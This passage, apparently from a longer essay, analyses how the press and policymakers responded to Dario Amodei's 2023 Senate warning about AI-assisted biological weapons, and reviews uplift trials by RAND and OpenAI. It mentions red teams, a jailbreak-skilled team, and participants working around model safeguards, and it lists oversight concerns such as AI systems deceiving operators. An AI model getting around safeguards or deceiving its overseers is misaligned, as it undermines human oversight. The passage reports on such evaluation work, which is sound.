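Reporters at the hearing challenged Amodei's forecast little more than the senators did. Most shortened it and left out some of its qualifications. Stronger criticism came later, much of it about what Anthropic stood to gain.

### The first reports

The headline of Bartz's Reuters story, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, names the senators first, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) and The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023) start with the witnesses. Fox News and The Washington Times (2023) also covered the hearing that day. The table shows which of four qualifications each story kept.

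| | Models of 2023 were unreliable | A risk, not a certainty | Forecast assumed no safeguards | Evidence was unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz, for Reuters | No | Partly | No | No |
| Bloomberg | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fox News | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The Washington Times | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| The Washington Post | No | Yes | Partly | No |

Fox News covered the testimony best, mainly by quoting Amodei at length. Bartz quoted him as saying that current tools "can fill in some of these steps" but left out the next words, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". She then joined the end of his forecast to his next sentence, which cut the words "substantial risk" and his timeframe of two to three years. She did report that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon, but that was more reassuring than what Amodei had said, since he thought the models could already help a little.

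The Washington Times opened with a warning that AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons" and gave the more careful version further down. Bloomberg left out the study and the date. It also reported that Amodei had warned that AI was much closer to overtaking human intelligence than anticipated, which was more Bengio's theme than his.

IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper, reprinted the Post's story in full. The reprint also omitted the study, and it first gave the timeframe as "in as little as two years" and only later as two or three years. The Post wrote that Amodei feared people could use AI to create dangerous virus strains, though he had not mentioned viruses in his opening statement. It also wrote that attackers might get around "tight industry controls". If the Post meant controls on AI, this was nearly the opposite of the written forecast, which assumed that adequate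 safeguards would be missing.

Amodei left that condition out of his opening statement, so the reporters weren't mainly to blame for omitting it. Reuters, Bloomberg, Fox News and the Washington Times quoted only the opening statements from the hearing and therefore missed his later remarks about restraining AI. The Post quoted a shortened version of one, in which he said there would be "a bad time" without restraints. Reporters had to read the written testimony to find the condition itself.

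Three of the five stories mentioned Anthropic's study, but none told readers that the company had not published it. This omission, shown in the last column, is harder to excuse. Fox News reported that government officials had found the results "disquieting", which makes the evidence sound as though someone had checked it.

### "Bipartisan alarm"

Senators of both parties were alarmed about AI, and Blumenthal and Hawley were writing bills together. But the rest of the Reuters headline, "focusing on biological attack", fits Amodei's statement much better than what the senators said. Only Blumenthal took up the biological danger, while the others asked about elections, scams, music, Google, Taiwan and Kenyan contractors, among other things.

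For the Republican side, Bartz cited Hawley's call for safeguards to ensure that AI is "actually good for the American people". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, that line is part of Hawley's general list of priorities, and he goes straight on to complain about big companies' profits. Bartz may have filed her story before the questions began, which would explain why she described a focus that the hearing turned out not to have.

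The claim changed again as other outlets reused the copy. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reprinted the Reuters text but added to its headline that AI "could cause human extinction", and wrongly called the witness "Senator Dario Amodei". The extinction warning came from a line that Bartz attributed to Blumenthal's opening remarks. The official record does not contain that line, although Blumenthal did mention "potentially even human extinction" while summarising the witnesses' written testimony.

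Rossow's (2023) article on the website nft now, *Unchecked AI Could Create Bioweapons, Leaders Tell Congress*, presented AI itself as the maker of the weapons. But the word "unchecked" is closer to Amodei's written condition than anything in the other headlines.

### Amodei's complaint

Two weeks after the hearing, Patel published the interview in which he pressed Amodei to make the warning more concrete. He asked whether a model would explain in a single answer how to weaponise something. Amodei welcomed the chance to clarify, because "various people didn't understand the point or didn't understand what we'd done".

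Amodei described a misunderstanding in which someone asks a chatbot about a notorious disease, gets a frightening answer that was often already on Google, and presents it as evidence of the danger. He was worried about help with the missing steps and "not particularly worried" about answers like these.

The distinction is a good one, and it counts against demonstrations such as the MIT classroom exercise at least as much as it counts against Amodei's critics. It doesn't fit the first news stories very well, because their mistakes were about how well the models worked and how sure Amodei was. None of the five outlets claimed that Claude was dangerous because it would recite alarming facts, and three quoted or paraphrased his point about knowledge missing from Google and textbooks.

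Amodei himself was inconsistent about how likely the danger was, and a headline could have used either of his remarks. He told Patel that the trend "shows every sign" that in two or three years "we're going to have a real problem". A few minutes later he said the chance could be 50-50.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

The Post's story, as reprinted by IBJ, reported that some sceptics thought exaggerating what AI can do might be good for sales, an early version of the complaint about motive. A warning about biological weapons implies that the product is powerful and that the company selling it is responsible. Amodei also told senators in his opening statement that he was proud of launching Claude 2 and that it put many of Anthropic's safety improvements into practice.

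A more common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect established companies instead of the public. Blumenthal raised this danger at the hearing, saying that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and he wanted people to be able to sue AI companies as a check on it. He noted for the record that the witnesses were nodding.

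Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post on 29 October 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He accused Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, of giving them ammunition. LeCun feared that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies from China and the American West Coast would control what everyone reads and watches.

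Others besides the chief executives also had something to gain. Meta was giving its models away, and restrictions on open models would have hurt it. Marc Andreessen, who also railed against regulatory capture, was a venture capitalist. But the suspicion about the chief executives had some basis. Fortune (2023) quoted OpenAI explaining why it had stopped sharing its models openly and conceding that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". That is evidence about OpenAI, and Anthropic may have been different.

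Safety advocates replied that open models were the riskier choice regardless of who profited. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, which had long criticised Meta, told Fortune (2023) that releasing open models without guardrails was "completely irresponsible".

### The funders

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), an investigation of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One fellow worked for Blumenthal and had come directly from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow was helping with the senator's plans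 to license AI companies.

Bordelon reported that Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and that an Open Philanthropy official held one of the company's four board seats. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Daniela Amodei and had once been Dario's roommate.

Jason Matheny, who warned the Senate about AI and biological weapons before Amodei did, was part of the same network. RAND, which he ran, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for research on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. In September he joined the trust Anthropic had set up to help govern the company. The RAND grants can't have prompted his first warning, which he gave in March, but Open Philanthropy had also paid for almost all of the Georgetown University research centre he founded in 2019. His warning and Amodei's were therefore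 less independent than they might have looked to a senator.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that few companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench existing monopolies. She also feared that talk of catastrophe would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other problems AI was already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus on catastrophic risk "speculative science fiction".

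That description doesn't fit Amodei's testimony especially well, because he had asked senators to concentrate on human misuse within a few years, not on machines taking over. Venkatasubramanian's questions about what such claims were based on, how likely they were to come true, and how certain anyone was fit the testimony much better. Anthropic had answered the first question only in outline because it kept its data private.

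Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied serving anyone's commercial interests. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and RAND said that funders could not influence its conclusions. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) sided with the critics but noted that five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows, though it gave think tanks far more. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found several new groups with similar backing.

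Bordelon showed that people who shared Amodei's worries had unusual access to the Senate, but he did not report that any fellow helped arrange the July hearing or choose its witnesses.

### Who would pay for the rules

The main reply to the charge of capture came from Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson. He told Bordelon that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and leave start-ups alone because their systems are less dangerous. Jack Clark had also opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". But Amodei then asked the Senate to block the release of any new model that failed safety tests, which would affect a company selling a model in a similar way to a licensing requirement.

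Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic. In 2023 he accepted that strict standards might slow AI development, which would be serious for a company that depends on selling AI. Under the plan he published in June 2026, outsiders would test Anthropic's models for four kinds of danger, including biological weapons, and the government could block or reverse a release. The company would also have to protect its models against theft and promptly report safety incidents. The tests would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power.

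The threshold addresses the worry about a ten-person start-up well, but it does less for a company trying to catch up with Anthropic, because the cost of compliance doesn't grow in proportion to a company's size. If testing costs $10 million per model, that is 1% of the budget for a company that spends $1 billion on training, but 10% for a challenger that has just crossed the threshold with $100 million. Start-ups that build on other companies' open-weight models would also suffer if the tests prevented the release of those models. The rules could therefore hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, even if they cost Anthropic a lot of money.

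The forecast could be right even if the proposals favoured Anthropic. Motive matters here mostly because outsiders couldn't examine the study and had to decide how much to trust the people describing it.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same accusation, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had supported California's new law requiring AI developers to disclose their safety practices.

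Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a rebuttal aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

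Critics were still citing the testimony in July 2026. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller quoted Amodei's remark to senators about open models and "a very dangerous path" and presented it as part of a plan to crush competition. Miller left out Amodei's reassurances, just before that remark, about existing and smaller open models.

That month Nvidia's chief executive led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that less capable open models were "a public good". Yet Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all just endorsed outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that all three already had the lawyers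 and security teams to handle such testing, and that critics feared regulatory capture.

Axios reported that export controls forced two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks that summer, after the White House flagged a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The episode makes it harder to believe that Anthropic would only gain from a stronger regulator. It also shows that the company will argue with the government when a restriction affects its own products.

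The quarrel resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and were making business difficult for the whole industry. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the older suspicion that the warnings were a sales pitch, though they might impress corporate customers and frighten everyone else.

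In a post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power but attributed this to the computing power it needs, not to regulation. Sacks replied that frontier AI is too powerful to centralize, and said Amodei believes it is too powerful to distribute. He also argued that a regulator would make AI models queue for approval and handicap the United States against China.

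In 2023, Amodei complained that people misunderstood his warning. By 2026, he was complaining that clips on social media made him sound gloomier than he was, according to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He thought the public's real problem was distrust of companies and governments, which advertising wouldn't cure. In his view, the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Three years after the hearing, Amodei and his critics were arguing about who should control AI, and biology came up only in passing, in his list of "cyber/bio/alignment risks".

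## What governments and AI companies did afterwards

There is little direct evidence that Amodei's warning influenced policy, although the quarrel over his motives assumed that it had. The senators' framework of September 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI and the senators' 2025 bill do not cite his testimony. The Centre for the Governance of AI cited it in the policy paper that 1a3orn criticised, but that paper had no legal force. Otherwise, the best evidence of influence is that people from the hearing or from Anthropic later put similar ideas into policies. Some policies resemble the testimony only because both drew on older proposals.

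### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, about six weeks after the hearing. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections", according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

The framework was a short list of principles, not yet a bill, and AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces its text. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit them, and its staff would have to follow strict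 conflict-of-interest rules, which addressed Blumenthal's worry about regulatory capture. The senators also wanted to let people sue AI companies and to use export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries.

Amodei had asked for testing, incident reports and a secure supply chain, and the senators adopted several of his proposals. But they did not mention biological weapons, the danger he had used to justify those proposals. The harms they named were fake sexual images, child abuse material and election interference, and their national security section was about rival countries, not individuals or terrorist groups.

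Amodei wasn't the first to propose these remedies, either. Sam Altman had suggested licences in May, and Axios' *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat* (2023) reports that Hawley was already circulating five principles for AI legislation in early June. At the July hearing, Blumenthal introduced his list, which included outside testing and a new regulator, as "building on our previous hearing" (Godsoe, *US Senate pt. II*). Bengio had asked for licences and Russell for an agency, while Amodei told Hawley he didn't mind which agency did the work. The senators who wrote the framework had heard Amodei testify, so he may well have strengthened their resolve, but they would probably have written something similar without him.

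"Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal said at a hearing on 12 September 2023. "The only question is how soon and what?" (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He had hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, but a year after the hearing he was still calling the framework a draft (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*).

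At that later hearing, on 17 September 2024, William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, testified that the company's newest model was the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Helping experts is a smaller step, though, than making many more people capable of an attack. Saunders also supported the senators' framework.

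### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's own rules have the closest connection to the testimony. On 19 September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to protect models more strictly as they become more dangerous. The company modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens.

Anthropic placed the Claude of the time at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for biological weapons, but were too unreliable to be useful or added nothing to what a search engine could provide. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that had some ability to act autonomously. The misuse criterion depends on uplift, which the red-teaming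 study had not measured, so Anthropic had to develop ways to estimate it.

Anthropic promised not to release an ASL-3 model if expert red teams found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The first misuse tests it planned were for biology. It described them as a more systematic version of its recent red teaming, so they built on the study behind the testimony, and the same people were in charge.

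In the policy, Anthropic also tried to work out what the "appropriate guardrails" in Amodei's written forecast might be. But the policy bound only Anthropic, which could rewrite it. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

### A box of test tubes at the White House

Rocco Casagrande, whose firm had red-teamed Claude, went to the White House grounds to brief officials privately on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses, according to Bloomberg Law. He brought a black box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, that held a dozen test tubes of ingredients. A chatbot had supplied the recipe, and the ingredients could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly.

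MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* dates the White House briefing to 2023, the same year as the hearing, although the story appeared in August 2024. According to the same source, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, a co-author of the paper on the classroom exercise, asked ChatGPT for the instructions and packed the box, which a colleague then took to the White House.

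The year alone isn't enough to tell whether officials saw the box before or after 25 July. Casagrande had been working with AI developers since February, so either is possible, and the briefing may not have resulted from the testimony. It also may not have been the briefing Amodei mentioned to senators, because he was talking about Anthropic's results and the recipe in the box came from ChatGPT.

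Like other red teaming by experts, the box reveals little about what a novice could do. Most testers produce only a transcript, while Esvelt also showed that he could get the materials, though nobody assembled them.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the hearing. It required companies to tell the federal government when they were training very powerful models, how they were protecting those models from theft, and what their red teams had found. Until the government wrote its own guidance on red teaming, companies had to report any results about "lowering the barrier to entry" to biological weapons for non-state actors, the people Amodei was worried about.

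The order set interim thresholds in computing power:

- 10²⁶ operations to train a model of any kind, roughly five times outside estimates for GPT-4
- 10²³ operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences
- 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster, whose owner had to report its existence and location.

The second threshold was a thousand times lower than the first because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Such models are usually not LLMs, so this part of the order addressed a different danger from the one in Amodei's testimony.

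A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, as Epoch AI estimated, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10²⁴ three years later, and its developer would no longer have to report it. The drafters anticipated this and told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly.

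The order's definition of a dangerous model also included models with safeguards, since users might get around the safeguards. But Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block a release, and the order only gave it information.

The order's language on biology can't have originated in the testimony, because the White House had used almost the same phrase, "lower barriers to entry", in the companies' voluntary commitments four days before Amodei spoke. Anthropic may still have had some influence, since it had briefed government officials on its findings before the hearing. If so, that influence came through private meetings, which are much harder for outsiders to examine than a public hearing.

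Biden's order also led to rules on synthetic genetic material. In 2024 the administration issued a policy meant to make suppliers screen buyers of genetic components that could be used in a biological weapon.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duties. In May he told officials to revise the screening policy by August. The new version had still not appeared more than a year after that deadline, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026. A White House official said the Biden policy had been inadequate and technically limited and that the administration was strengthening it.

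Former officials also told the Post that the White House's biosecurity team had shrunk from as many as 30 people under Biden to a small, changing group. At times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The administration became more interested in overseeing AI in the spring of 2026, but mainly because new models could break into computer networks. By August it was also meeting with OpenAI about biological risks.

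### The senators try again

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025, two years after their framework. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced models would have to take part and, if asked, hand over code, training data and the model itself. Anyone who released an advanced model, including an open-weight one, without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

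The department would have to use jailbreaks at least as good as those expected in the real world, and red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Much of the work would be classified. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would cover subjects including what the tests had found about "weaponization potential" and AI systems that deceive their operators. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

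A company could comply with the bill by taking part in the tests and giving the department what it asked for, even if its model failed. If the tests showed that a model could supply every missing step in making a weapon, the department would report the danger to the developer, but the bill gives it no power to stop the release on those grounds. The bill would therefore meet Amodei's request for better measurement more fully than his request for mandatory safety standards.

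In 2025, the senators who had questioned Amodei about testing proposed a law that would require it, so the bill is loosely connected to the hearing. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office described the proposed programme as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action since. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, they cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites, and they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Amodei had made a similar point to them in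 2023, saying that "private action is not enough" (*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*).

They met resistance from their own leaders. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Other senators were working on a bill closer to Amodei's original request. A draft would have let the government block unsafe models, made AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

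By the end of the month, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, who had attended the 2023 hearing, said their talks on AI safety had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Congress found it easier to act on harms that had already happened. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley's bill to protect children from chatbots that produce sexual content, encourage self-harm or act as emotional companions (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Parents of children who had died or hurt themselves watched the vote. There were no comparable victims of biological attacks to attend. A House subcommittee did hold a hearing on AI and biosecurity in December 2025, where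 the Johns Hopkins physician Jassi Pannu testified (*Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, 2025).

### Amodei's three requests in December 2026

**The supply chain.** The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China since October 2022, nine months before Amodei testified, so he was asking Congress to strengthen an existing policy. In a June 2026 essay on AI policy, he credited the controls with much of America's lead in AI but wanted the government to expand and tighten them. He considered two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step.

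Chip controls do little directly to prevent a biological attack. An attacker who can download a capable model doesn't need to train one. In July 2026, OpenAI said its tests indicated that leading Chinese open-weight models lacked the protections found in American ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The controls may delay such models by limiting Chinese developers' computing power.

In June 2026, Amodei was still asking for his other supply-chain measure, mandatory cybersecurity for frontier developers. That month Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but it only encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early access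 helps the government prepare for what a model can do, but it doesn't protect the model from theft.

**Testing and auditing.** At the federal level, AI companies have made promises but face no binding tests of the kind Amodei asked for. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

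The companies will choose their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Reuters quoted the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is about AI systems misbehaving, a different problem from a terrorist asking a model for help. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), reported that the companies' plans for technical controls would also cover biosecurity.

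Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also made the July 2023 promises. The new promises are more specific because they have deadlines and involve outside auditors, but they are no easier to enforce.

The White House has its own framework for reviewing frontier models, but it had not released it by September 2026, when advocacy groups asked it to. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework to write good laws.

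States have gone further than Congress. With Anthropic's support, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to be more open about safety. These laws are relevant to one weakness of the 2023 testimony, which was that its evidence was secret.

**Measurement.** Amodei wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to have the money to develop good tests. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Amodei had also endorsed the National AI Research Resource, which a federal task force had proposed before he testified and which began as a pilot project in January 2024. The government has done more on this request than on his other two since the hearing, though a pilot and a small office are less than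 he wanted.

Biosecurity experts would help decide what such tests should look for, but the government has been less willing to fund their field. The Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, found that federal spending on biosecurity peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The administration proposed further cuts.

### Urgency in 2023, caution in hindsight

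In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gave his own explanation for the lack of binding rules. He wrote that by 2023 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day produce biological weapons that threatened millions, but less clear what form the risks would take, how to test for them and how to reduce them. Laws written too early, he argued, might have forced companies to do pointless work while missing the worst dangers.

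Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, he wrote that if the company gave itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, 95% of the effort would probably go to requirements that turned out to matter very little, and the list would miss some of the biggest risks. Anthropic could revise its own policy, but Congress rarely revises a law quickly. He said this was why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

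This is a reasonable argument, but it is hard to find in the testimony, where Amodei urged senators to act quickly and didn't warn that acting too early might be a mistake. Yet when California considered a binding law a year later, Anthropic asked legislators to greatly narrow the state's power to act before a catastrophe. It eventually told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

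Amodei's 2023 and 2026 positions are easier to reconcile if he was asking in 2023 for a short law with flexible standards. Congress could have required outside testing and left the details to NIST, which would have fit his view that the rules should change as the tests improved. His 2026 objection applies mainly to laws that spell out in advance what companies must do, and he didn't explain why a more flexible law would have failed.

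He also gave a political reason, which may be the more important one. He wrote that disclosure laws, chip controls and better data "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible", because most policymakers weren't yet convinced that AI was unlike other technologies. That is consistent with what happened to the senators' framework, which had support from both parties but didn't become a bill for two years. If Congress wouldn't have passed a testing law anyway, Anthropic lost little by concentrating on disclosure, but it also means that politics was the obstacle and uncertainty about how to write a good law mattered less.

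By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here", but his main example was the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in computer systems. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow". That is noticeably weaker than the forecast in his testimony, and he published it about a month before the forecast's two to three years were up.

He added in a footnote that severe biological risks might be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and the damage could be far greater. That makes it more dangerous to wait for clear evidence before passing a law. Software companies can often fix a weakness after someone reports it, but there might be no undeniable evidence that AI can help someone carry out a biological attack until someone has used it to do so.

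## Controlled trials of AI help with biology

Researchers can test how much AI helps people with dangerous biology without waiting for an attack. In a controlled trial, they compare people who have an AI model with similar people who don't. Anthropic's 2023 expert study lacked this comparison, so it could show what Claude knew but not how much difference Claude made.

Suppose people using a model score six out of ten on a task. That is alarming if similar people with only the internet score two, but it means little if they also score six. Assigning the model at random makes it less likely that one group was more able to begin with. A trial also captures mistakes that ordinary users make but experts rarely do, such as asking poor questions, believing wrong answers, or forgetting to use the model when it could help.

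### RAND's planning exercise

RAND was running a trial of this kind by mid-August 2023. Its report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), lists Amodei's testimony among the concerns that prompted the research. Twelve teams of three researchers played terrorists or other malicious groups and planned a biological attack on paper. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, a second also had an LLM, and a third had a different LLM. RAND did not name the two models.

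The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Combined | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Across both models, teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower than teams without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No team produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

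Casagrande, whose firm worked on the exercise with RAND, had given a more worrying preliminary account in December 2023. He wrote that the teams with an LLM planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the scientific side. The final report, published the following month, found no significant difference on either side. The teams with an LLM were ahead on operations by 0.31 points. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

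It is unclear why the two accounts differ. Casagrande may have been relying on earlier scores. The experts scored the plans before a two-day meeting and again after discussing them, and the average score fell by more than half a point. He may also have been thinking mainly of LLM A, whose teams were 0.88 points ahead on operations, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. One of those teams had focused on operations instead of biology and had the worst biology score of any team, so its good operational score may have had little to do with the model.

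With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. Who was on a team also seemed to matter more than whether it had an LLM. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds, and all three had an LLM. Two of them knew little about biology or LLMs, and they came last and third from last among the 15 teams. The other team was skilled at jailbreaking and came first, but its members got their best material from academic papers, and fewer experts marked their plan than the others.

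The models had safeguards, which makes the result less relevant to Amodei's forecast about models without effective safeguards. LLM A refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. LLM B refused less often, but its users spent time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers.

RAND announced in January 2024 that LLMs "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the findings of a study that tested only planning. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that they didn't know how far the models of 2023 were from being useful.

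RAND had taken money from Open Philanthropy for work on these risks, yet it published a reassuring result. This counts against the suspicion that it would report whatever suited its funders.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI reported a larger trial the same month in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course each attempted five written research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. In both groups, half had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version answered dangerous questions, but the other group had the ordinary version and lost time trying to get past its safeguards.

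Experts who didn't know which participants had used the model marked the answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. It did not save participants time or make the tasks seem easier to them.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. It tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, or about 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three significant results, so OpenAI used a stricter threshold. It acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy.

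The statistical correction is standard practice, but OpenAI doubted that it suited this subject. Such corrections guard against false alarms, and missing a real danger may be worse here. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that nobody knew how much uplift should cause concern.

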